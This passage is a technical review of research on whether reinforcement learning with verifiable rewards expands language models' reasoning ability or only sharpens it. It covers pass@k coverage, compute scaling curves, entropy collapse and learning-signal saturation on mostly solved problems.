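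Chess also allows a more direct test, because a position has few enough legal moves that researchers can estimate the probability of each. Shen and colleagues did this by averaging over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 changed so little.

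The researchers also tested whether RL had raised every move's probability to the same power, α, which would be pure sharpening. The best-fitting α grew during training, so RL did sharpen the model on average, but the fit was only moderate and α varied widely between positions. Using the same power for every move also can't change how the moves rank, so it can't bring a lower-ranked move into the top three.

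Sharpening whole responses, as Karan and Du's power sampling does, can change that order, so these results do not rule out that kind of sharpening. The 5% threshold is also high. A move with a probability of 4% has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so making it more likely could count as ordinary sharpening. The case for new ability is stronger when a puzzle needs several such moves in a row, because their probabilities multiply.

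RL improved the moves the models considered in their reasoning, including the replies they expected from the opponent. The models also considered more alternatives, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

### What the ceiling on a training curve means

If RL only sharpens existing ability, its gains should eventually run out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the gains do level off, and that they follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

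R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose the score starts at 0.30, the ceiling is 0.60 and B is 1. The score is then 0.45 at C_mid, 0.54 at four times that compute and 0.58 at 16 times.

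Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to a model's average success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the same collection as the training problems. Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

The ceiling, A, depends on the particular combination of model, training method and problems, so it shouldn't be read as the limit of what the base model could already do. With the model unchanged, using higher numerical precision in the network's final layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. Longer responses and larger batches also raised it. Like pass@1, A is an average success rate, so it is a poor measure of coverage.

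Model size mattered a great deal. Khatri and colleagues also trained a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, which is a mixture-of-experts model (it uses only part of its network for each token). Its performance ceiling was much higher, and it outperformed the smaller model with one-sixth of the RL compute.

### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

Most of the chess runs were too short to reveal a ceiling. Shen and colleagues therefore used a straight-line approximation to the sigmoid, in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to pass@1. They then related this line to the model's pretraining:

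R = f(L) + g(N, D) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the model's prediction error at the end of pretraining, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the expected score at a fixed amount of RL compute, C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute.

Models that predicted human games better in pretraining scored higher after RL. At the largest amount of RL compute, the rank correlation between prediction error and score was −0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL, and model size had a smaller effect on the rate of improvement.

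The law implies that RL's share of compute should grow as the total budget grows. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32% along the line of best measured results. Shen and colleagues also used the law to extrapolate to other budgets. There, the best share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first becomes the best choice to 28% at the budget for a 680-million-parameter model. For comparison, Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

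There is little reason to expect the chess percentages to hold for language models. They are also the shares that give the highest pass@1, which rises whether RL adds new ability or makes old ability more reliable. A developer who wanted the highest pass@16 would often have done better with more pretraining.

Shen and colleagues found the same relationships in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with lower prediction error again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. This experiment measured only pass@1, so it did not test whether RL makes solutions the model almost never produces more likely in language, as it does in chess.

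### Coverage in larger language models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that RL's effect on coverage depends heavily on the task. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. Pass@1024 mostly fell in mathematics, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym planning task not used in training, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose on BoxNet, although its pass@1 fell.

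The training data mattered too. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change in its coverage of CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

To explain these differences, Cheng and colleagues treat a response as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In an idealised version of RL, training on other problems leaves only some of the base model's strategies in use on a new problem, and their relative frequencies stay the same. If S is the set of strategies that survive and M is the set that works on the new problem, the chance of choosing a working strategy becomes

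π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

where π₀ is the probability the base model gives to a set of strategies. Suppose the base model uses three strategies with probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and only the rarest works. If training eliminates the most common one, the working strategy's probability rises to 0.1%, and pass@1024 rises from 10% to 64%. If training eliminates the rarest, the model can no longer solve the problem. Coverage can therefore rise or fall substantially although the model has learned no new strategy, and the gain on BoxNet may be an example.

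The researchers also drew 16 responses to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before and after RL, and had a language model group the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming problem, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16 responses.

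Sixteen responses are too few to show that the base model lacked these strategies. If it used a strategy 5% of the time, 44% of sixteen-response samples would not include it. The model could certainly use binary search, since it did so on another problem in the same set.

### A trillion parameters

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the largest public test in *Ring-Zero*. They trained Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, a model with a trillion parameters, by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. Early in training, both pass@1 and pass@1024 rose. Pass@1024 then levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that RL first goes through a "discovery" phase, in which the model becomes able to solve more problems, and then a longer "sharpening" phase, in which it solves them more reliably.

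*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* described the opposite order, with narrowing early in training and expansion later. The models the studies started from may explain some of this difference. According to Tang and colleagues, their pretrained model rarely wrote out its reasoning step by step, so it had much to gain from learning to do so. A model that had already learned to reason at length from another model's outputs would have less to gain.

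The early rise in pass@1024 is evidence of new ability if that means solving problems the model previously couldn't solve in 1,024 attempts. But the model was also learning to finish its responses in the required format, and its maximum response length was growing from 4,000 tokens toward 64,000, so some of the newly solved problems may have required only longer responses or correct formatting. The later plateau is also ambiguous, because a model that already solves nearly every problem in a benchmark at least once in 1,024 attempts can't improve much on this measure.

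Tang and colleagues describe the discovery phase as unlocking "dormant" abilities, and they call the knowledge acquired in pretraining a "rigid upper bound" on what RL can achieve. Their experiments don't test that bound. Testing it would require knowing what the pretraining data lacked.

Larger size clearly improved pass@1. The trillion-parameter model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model scored 71.7% after 5,200. But when the researchers trained the smaller base model to imitate responses from their RL-trained model, it scored 86.2%. The smaller model was evidently capable of much better reasoning than it had reached through RL, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' comparison of RLVR and distillation.

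### Attempts and rounds of interaction

A model that uses tools can use the result of one step to choose the next, which repeated attempts at a single answer cannot replace. For instance, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to search for the film and read the director's name before it can search for the director.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version of pass@k for tasks that involve tool use. Pass@(k,T) is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction. In each round the agent takes an action, such as a search, and sees the result. Researchers estimate it the same way as pass@k, counting an attempt as a success only if it succeeds within T rounds. When T = 0, the agent has no tools and pass@(k,T) equals pass@k.

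The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, half needing two separate searches and half needing two chained searches. One copy learned by GRPO, with a reward for the right answer, and the other by SFT, from one scripted demonstration per question. The table shows how many of 100 test problems of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. The last two columns compare the RL model with the base model.

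| Kind of problem | Base | SFT | RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do on chained searches. With one attempt, the base model scored 36.3% and the RL model 33.5%, but the RL model overtook it at about four attempts and led by 4 points at 64. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse pattern in mathematics.

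Five gains against one loss is weak evidence, though. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time (a two-sided sign test). The result also depends on when training stopped, since a checkpoint 150 steps earlier solved 78 of the chained problems, only one more than the base model. And 64 failures do not show that the base model could not solve the five gained problems.

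The evidence that RL did better than SFT is stronger. Of the ten chained-search problems that only one of the two models solved, the RL model solved nine. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The scripted demonstrations may partly explain the SFT model's weaker result, because that model tried only about 15 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the RL model.

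The results also cast doubt on the idea that RL mainly taught the model to chain searches. If it had, the RL model's lead should have grown as the search limit rose. With 64 attempts per problem, it led by 4 points whether it could search five times or only once. With no searches, it led by 6 points, 9% to 3%.

Zhai and colleagues' own explanation is close to the sharpening view. They found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the RL model's search queries and lower probability to its reasoning about the search results. They conclude that RL shifted probability among strategies the base model already had, toward those that made better use of those results.

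### A broader test, and what the gains cost

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, provide much broader evidence. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four main tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it writes a program, sees which tests failed and revises the program. BFCL tests software tool use, and InterCode-SQL tests database queries.

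The RL models stayed ahead of their base models at every number of attempts up to 128. The same was true with two other RL algorithms, with two models outside the Qwen3 family, and on Terminal-Bench, a more realistic set of command-line tasks. In mathematics, by contrast, base models tend to catch up by 128 attempts. A base model that fails a task 128 times may still be able to solve it, however.

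The lead depended on the agent having enough turns. The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the maximum turns and with all of them. The maximum was 70 turns for FrozenLake, 24 for BFCL and 10 for the other two tasks. "Mixed" is a training variant described below.

| Model and task | Base, ¼ of turns | RL, ¼ of turns | Mixed, ¼ of turns | Base, all turns | RL, all turns | Mixed, all turns |
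|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| 4B, DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| 4B, BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| 4B, InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| 8B, FrozenLake | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| 8B, DeepCoder-MT | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| 8B, BFCL | 4.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 37.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
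| 8B, InterCode-SQL | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

The RL models beat their base models in all eight comparisons when they had the full number of turns, but with only a quarter of the turns they were behind in seven and tied in the other. The largest drop was on DeepCoder-MT, where the larger RL model fell 11 points behind its base model. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks can't be completed in so few turns, but an agent could in principle solve any of the programming and database tasks in a single turn.

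To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both 4-billion-parameter models in the same situations and compared their next actions. They calculated the exact value of every move in FrozenLake and scored each DeepCoder-MT program by the share of tests it passed. The RL model's actions were better in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in DeepCoder-MT. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for completing the whole task rose by 0.33 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.10.

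The RL model was better than the base model at recovering from mistakes. When the researchers had inserted an error, it chose the better action about two-thirds of the time. Starting from the same errors, it completed 51.3% of the FrozenLake tasks, compared with 38.6% for the base model, and 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9%. It also tended to do worse than the base model early in an attempt and better later.

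The reward may explain this, because an agent earned as much for finishing on its last turn as on its first. It had little reason to get its first program right if it could use the test results to repair it. Programming scores may also understate the value of some steps, because an imperfect program can reveal what needs fixing. But an agent that relies on correcting its mistakes is risky where an action can't be undone. Zhu and colleagues give financial and database operations as examples.

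The researchers reduced this weakness by varying the number of turns during training, from a tenth of the maximum to the maximum, and telling the agent how many turns it had left. This method, BudgetMix, raised scores by an average of 7.5 points over standard RL when the agent had a quarter of the maximum turns, and it preserved the gains when the agent had all of them. Single-step quality on DeepCoder-MT no longer declined. The weakness therefore came largely from always training with the same generous limit. Rewarding each step also helped in FrozenLake, where the researchers could calculate each step's exact value, but it was less effective in realistic tasks, where even a strong language model could not judge single steps reliably.

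Whether these agents gained new ability again depends on whether we measure single steps or whole tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the base model gave the RL model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own, but the two models gave enormously different probabilities to a complete successful attempt. Part of that difference comes from wording, because the calculation included the agent's written reasoning. The rest is consistent with an agent that combines familiar actions into long sequences the base model would rarely complete, much as Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine functions it could already apply.

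### What frontier models can and cannot add

The strongest models use far more pretraining and RL than most of these experiments, and companies publish too little to show what each contributed. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. This result does not settle whether RL adds new ability or sharpens existing ability, because no public comparison separates the effects of pretraining, RL and large-scale search.

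## Why the learning signal fades once most answers are right

Training software computes each update from the rewards that the model's responses earn. When nearly every response to a question earns the same reward, there is little difference between rewards to learn from, so the update shrinks toward zero even if the model could still learn something from the question.

### The gradient of a success rate

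As before, p is the success rate on a problem. For any response y, let s(y) = ∇ log π(y) be its score, the direction in which changing the weights raises the response's log-probability fastest. Adding up π(y) · s(y) over the correct responses gives

∇p = p · S₊

where S₊ is the average score of correct responses. Let S₋ be the average score of wrong ones. Probabilities always sum to 1, so no update can make every response more likely at once, and the average score over all responses is zero:

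p · S₊ + (1 − p) · S₋ = 0

It follows that S₊ = (1 − p)(S₊ − S₋), and therefore

∇p = p(1 − p)(S₊ − S₋)

The term in brackets is the direction that separates right responses from wrong ones. The factor in front of it is the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. This variance is largest when the model succeeds half the time and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which weakens this effect. In a very large group, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). Weighting these by how often they occur gives an average update of

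√(p(1 − p)) · (S₊ − S₋)

Kim and colleagues derive the same weight for GRPO and its common variants. The table compares the factors. The values for 16 rollouts are lower because the answers in some groups are all right or all wrong, and those groups contribute nothing.

| Success rate | No normalisation | GRPO, very large group | GRPO, 16 rollouts | Chance that all 16 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
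| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.002% |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.037 | 85% |

Suppose a model makes a single choice between a right and a wrong answer, and training adjusts one number that controls the choice. The bracketed term is then constant. Without normalisation, raising the probability of the right answer from 95% to 99% takes 3.4 times as long as raising it from 50% to 95%, compared with 1.4 times as long under GRPO's normalisation.

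In a real model the bracket changes too, so the factor alone doesn't determine the size of the gradient. Common optimisers such as AdamW, which Kim and colleagues used, also rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients. A mostly solved problem still counts for less than a half-solved one in the same batch, but a factor of 0.1 doesn't mean that the weights move a tenth as far. If the whole batch is mostly solved, the rescaling also enlarges the random noise in the gradient estimate.

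### A group of 16 rollouts

When all 16 rollouts are right, every advantage is zero. When 15 are right, the mean reward is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +0.26 and the wrong one has about −3.87. The update therefore pushes hard against a single response, which may contain an informative mistake or may only have an arithmetic slip or have run out of tokens. The little signal that remains is therefore also noisy. At a success rate of 99%, the model must attempt a problem in about seven groups of 16 rollouts, on average, before a group contains an error.

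In *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), Kim and colleagues count a question as saturated if the model answers it correctly in more than 15/16 of its attempts. Of the 7,500 MATH training questions, 61% were saturated for their starting model, including 2,455 that it answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The number grows as a model learns, and another 443 questions had become saturated by step 80.

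GRPO's advantages are all zero when every rollout is wrong, just as they are when every rollout is right. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 44% chance of getting all 16 rollouts wrong, and at 1% the chance is 85%. Because all-wrong groups give no learning signal, Sun and colleagues needed partial credit to start training on DELTA.

A model can also start getting nearly every answer wrong late in training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as its responses grew until they hit the token limit. Accuracy then stayed near zero. Most updates around that time had no differences in reward to learn from, so training did little to help the model recover.

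Test scores can also stall for reasons other than a fading signal. In Chen and colleagues' run, success on the training questions kept rising after the validation score had levelled off. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) likewise reports that a variant with a higher training reward did only marginally better on tests. The rewards were still changing these models, but little of what they learned carried over to new problems.

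### What the reward cannot tell apart

Wen and colleagues' formula shows that rewarding only the final answer favours sound reasoning on average, and only to the extent that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. This preference nearly disappears on a problem the model already solves most of the time.

Suppose half of a model's rollouts on a problem use a sound method that is right 99% of the time, and the other half use a shortcut that is right 97% of the time. The overall success rate is 98%, and the average advantages are only +0.07 for the sound method and −0.07 for the shortcut. The shortcut might fail half the time on a slightly different problem, but training on this one would not reveal that.

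*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that, among models trained with scarce data or unreliable rewards, those that saturated quickly reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support those answers. Their responses remained varied, so a researcher who took variety as a sign of healthy exploration would have missed the problem.

Training may still change which correct route the model takes. Chen and colleagues argue that routes the model already favours appear in more rollouts and so are reinforced more often. Probability concentrates on a shrinking subset of correct responses, even after the success rate has stopped rising. Which routes remain likely depends on how common they were and on chance in sampling, and the reward does nothing to keep a rare but sound route from disappearing.

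### Other terms in the loss, and imitation

Many training runs add terms to the loss that do not depend on whether answers are right. One is the penalty for drifting from a reference copy, usually called a KL penalty because it measures the drift by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a sampled response, a common estimate of this divergence is

ρ − log ρ − 1

where ρ is the response's probability under the reference copy divided by its probability under the current model. The estimate is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. An entropy term encourages the model to spread its probability over more tokens.

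When every advantage is zero, the KL penalty still pulls the model back toward the reference copy, and the entropy term still makes its responses more varied. If the extra variety leads to some wrong answers, groups again contain both right and wrong answers, and the reward signal returns. But many recent methods omit the KL penalty. Kim and colleagues set its weight to zero, and *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) drops it because its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or harmful.

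SFT behaves differently because it trains on every token of its examples. It pushes up each token's raw score (logit) with strength 1 − π, where π is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a model solves a problem 99% of the time but gives the next token of the example solution a probability of 0.3. SFT still pushes toward that token with strength 0.7. The signal fades only when the model can predict the example's wording, so SFT can teach a new method for a problem the model already solves. However, much of the signal can also go toward matching the example's phrasing.

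This advantage depends on examples from elsewhere. If a model imitates its own newly sampled correct responses, as in rejection fine-tuning, the average update is S₊ = (1 − p)(S₊ − S₋), which also goes to zero as the success rate p approaches 100%.

### The entropy law

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain the plateau differently. They argue that a model pays for better performance with entropy, and that progress stops when it has no entropy left to spend. In their runs, which had no KL penalty, they trained eleven models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms. Entropy fell steeply at first and then drifted toward zero, while test performance rose and levelled off. They fitted the relationship with

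R = −a · e^H + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. When entropy reaches zero, e^H equals 1, so the predicted ceiling is b − a.

Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.8 and entropy starts at 0.6. The formula then gives a starting score of 0.25. The score rises to 0.40 when entropy has halved and to 0.47 when entropy is 0.1, and it cannot exceed 0.50. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, and 76% of the gain came in those steps. In the made-up example, the same fall in entropy would bring 79% of the gain.

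Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces choices the model already prefers. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, raising the first to 0.95 lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20. Raising the second to 0.2 instead increases the entropy to 0.50. Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance between how probable a token already is and how much the update changes its preference score. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which means the update tends to raise the scores of tokens that were already probable. They found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

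*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why entropy falls in GRPO even though its advantages average to zero. The paper proves that reinforcing a sufficiently probable response lowers entropy and discouraging such a response raises it, with larger changes for more probable responses. In its tests, correct responses were consistently more probable than wrong ones, so the decreases outweighed the increases.

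Low entropy can also weaken the gradient directly. According to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), uncontrolled entropy limits the size of the policy gradient. A model that is almost certain of every token has little room to change its probabilities, so the bracket S₊ − S₋ tends to be small. But saturation and low entropy can occur separately. A model with ten reliable ways to solve a problem can have high entropy and still get no reward signal. Low entropy can also come from nearly always making the same mistake, in which case the success rate is near zero.

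### Whether gains have to cost entropy

The fitted law is a correlation. Entropy and performance both change quickly at the start of a run and slowly later, so a smooth curve could fit them well even if neither caused the other. Experiments that control entropy are more informative about causation.

Cui and colleagues ran such experiments, limiting updates to the tokens that contributed most to the covariance. Their better method, KL-Cov, kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO had at its plateau. According to *Recipe* (2025), a guide in the documentation of the reinforcement learning library verl, the method raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. This supports the view that losing entropy can limit a model's performance, and shows that the ceiling depends on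 the training method.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, by Jin, Gao and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence against the claim that performance improves only as entropy falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy term that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. After an early dip, entropy returned to about that level and stayed near it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the ordinary run, which had improved quickly and then stalled.

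The law that Cui and colleagues fitted to runs without entropy control may still describe those runs accurately, but it doesn't set a limit on what the model can learn. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by discarding some positive rollouts when entropy was too low and some negative ones when it was too high. Their best schedule let entropy decline slowly to a chosen level, and the model kept improving for up to four times as long before levelling off. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training an agent, a variant of Cui and colleagues' other method held entropy between about 0.73 and 0.64, and the slight decline helped accuracy on simple questions.

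Low entropy does not always ruin performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* tested GTPO, a method that drove entropy close to zero early in training. The 7-billion-parameter model still finished at 71.0% on MATH500, compared with 77.2% for the best method, and the methods' rankings did not follow their entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites studies in which deliberately reducing entropy improved performance.

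Jin and colleagues also measured the correlation between entropy and average scores. The law implies a strong negative correlation, and they found one on LiveCodeBench (−0.89). But the correlation was between −0.15 and 0.09 on four mathematics benchmarks, and 0.42 on AIME 2024. Entropy collapse is one way training can stall, but entropy alone is a poor guide to how much more a model can learn.

### Improvement after saturation

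In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that training on a single problem can keep helping a model after it has learned to solve that problem. This would be surprising if an all-correct group taught the model nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time. In one problem, the model must find a wind speed, given that the pressure on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The base model could usually set up the solution but gave various values for the cube root in the last step.

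Training accuracy on this problem approached 100% within 100 steps. Over those steps, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to about 31.6%, and it gained another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Training on a geometry problem produced a larger late gain, 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, and a final average of 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including these two, produced an average of 35.9%.

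The early gains need no special explanation, because the model was still getting many answers wrong. The late gains are the real counterexample. For the sail problem, the gain was 14 points in the first 100 steps and only 3.4 in the next 1,440, as one would expect from a weak signal. The researchers also chose the reported checkpoint by its test scores, which makes the late gain look somewhat larger than it was.

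Part of the explanation is that the signal never quite reached zero. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with 8 rollouts per copy. Even at 99.9% accuracy, about one of those 128 groups would contain an error, and the wrong rollout would have an advantage of −2.65. In an ordinary run that visits each problem once per pass, the problem would produce such a group about once in 125 passes. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the policy gradient stayed above zero after step 100. They suggest that the entropy term sustained the errors by encouraging varied responses.

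They trained on the sail problem with different parts of the loss to find out what each term contributed. The table shows the best score on each benchmark.

| Terms in the loss | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty and weight decay | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Entropy term only | 63.4 | 8.8 |
| Policy gradient only | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Policy gradient and entropy term | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| All of these | 74.8 | 17.5 |

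The policy gradient produced most of the gain. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and often drives grokking in other networks, made little difference. The entropy term mattered more later, and without it the model improved little after step 150.

Much of the total gain came from learning to end responses in the required format. On MATH500, the base model put its final answer in the required box in only about 60% of responses, and roughly 40% of responses ended in repetition. Rewarding any readable final answer, right or wrong, raised its score from 36.0% to about 65%. According to the published abstract, only 8.6 points of the 37.6-point gain on MATH500 went beyond correcting the format. Formatting explains the late improvement less well. In the run on the sail problem, the share of boxed answers reached 97% by step 60 and then fell slightly, while MATH500 accuracy rose from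 69.8% to 74.0% by step 1,860.

Wang and colleagues propose that the solved problem limits exploration. The entropy term pushes the model to try different approaches, and the reward discourages any that make it fail a problem it could already solve. The remaining approaches may then help on other problems. They have not tested this directly, but the results of changing the answer key are consistent with it. When the key was a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, MATH500 accuracy reached only 57.0%. When the key was a number the model would never produce, so that it earned no rewards, accuracy reached 64.4%, about the same as with the entropy term alone.

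The reward depends only on the final answer. After about 1,400 training steps, the model's responses to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of unintelligible multilingual text but still earned the reward. Its responses to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

Another possible cause is that sharpening on one problem changes habits the model uses on others. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on single problems and rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, which were mostly wrong. On two unseen problems, its answers still changed from wrong to right. Two problems are very little evidence, but they show that the benefit need not come from anything the model learns about the training problem.

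Improvement after saturation also seems to depend on the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's performance began to decline before step 200 in almost every setting, and a distilled Qwen model trained on one example declined after about 100 steps. When *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the experiment with logic puzzles, training on one puzzle helped with other puzzles of the same type but rarely with other types. It concludes that training on one example mainly draws on abilities the model already has.

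## Whether to keep training on problems the model has mostly solved

Developers whose model solves most of its training problems have four options. They can keep training as before, discard the solved problems, concentrate on the unsolved ones, or change how the model trains on the solved ones so that it again makes mistakes it can learn from. Researchers have tested all four, mostly on small models and mathematics problems.

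### Continuing as before

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training questions for 20 epochs (passes through the set), with 8 rollouts per question. Questions that the model got right in at least 7 of 8 rollouts made up 16.0% of the training weight at first and 64.3% by the end.

For the first five of 20 epochs, the model improved on both the training questions and MATH-500. Over the last 15, its success rate on the training questions rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its MATH-500 score stayed near 72%. On two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% over those 15 epochs, and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

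A fading signal can't fully explain this stall, because the model was still improving on its training questions. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same disconnect in larger runs, where the final reward on the training questions was often only weakly related to accuracy on the validation set.

### The overtraining argument

Chen and colleagues call an update overtraining if it works on a problem that can no longer improve the measure of interest. Which problems these are depends on the measure. For pass@1, a rise of one percentage point in a problem's success rate, p, is worth the same wherever it starts. For pass@k, a small rise in p is worth

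d/dp [1 − (1−p)^k] = k(1−p)^(k−1)

times its size, and this factor shrinks very quickly as p grows. Raising a success rate from 0.1% to 1.1% lifts pass@256 from 23% to 94%. Raising it from 12.5% to 13.5% has no visible effect, because pass@256 was already within one part in 100 trillion of its maximum.

One success in eight rollouts suggests a success rate of 12.5%, so Chen and colleagues treat any problem with at least one success as finished for coverage. By that standard, most updates in ordinary RLVR are overtraining from the first epoch.

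This goes a little too far, since one success in eight doesn't prove that the true success rate is near 12.5%. A problem with a success rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of producing at least one success in eight rollouts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. But such cases are a minority, and the general point holds.

The reason unnecessary updates do harm is less obvious. Each update tends to reinforce the solution methods the model already favours. This can't reduce coverage on the training problem itself as long as the success rate there isn't falling, so the harm must reach other problems through the shared weights. Chen and colleagues measured the harm but did not trace how it spreads.

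### New successes and larger losses

If ordinary training keeps eroding coverage, pass@256 could fall even when the model learns to solve new problems, because larger losses on other problems could hide the gains. To look for such gains, Chen and colleagues gave the model 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from three benchmarks, before training and at six points during it.

The base model had failed 265 of these problems. After two epochs, the model solved 70 of them at least once, but by the end of training it solved only 38. Losses accumulated during training, and by the end the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

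Chen and colleagues also worked out how many of these changes could be luck. Suppose a problem has no successes before training and c afterwards. If training had made no difference, each success would have been about equally likely to fall in either set of attempts, so the chance that all c fell in the later set is roughly (1/2)^c, or 50% for one success and 3% for five. Of the 38 gained problems, 21 had a single success and only three had five or more. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five successes before training.

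An unchanged model would produce about as many gains as losses of this kind, so 32 losses against three gains is strong evidence that the losses are real. The evidence for the gains is much weaker, because with 265 problems, chance might produce almost as many clear cases.

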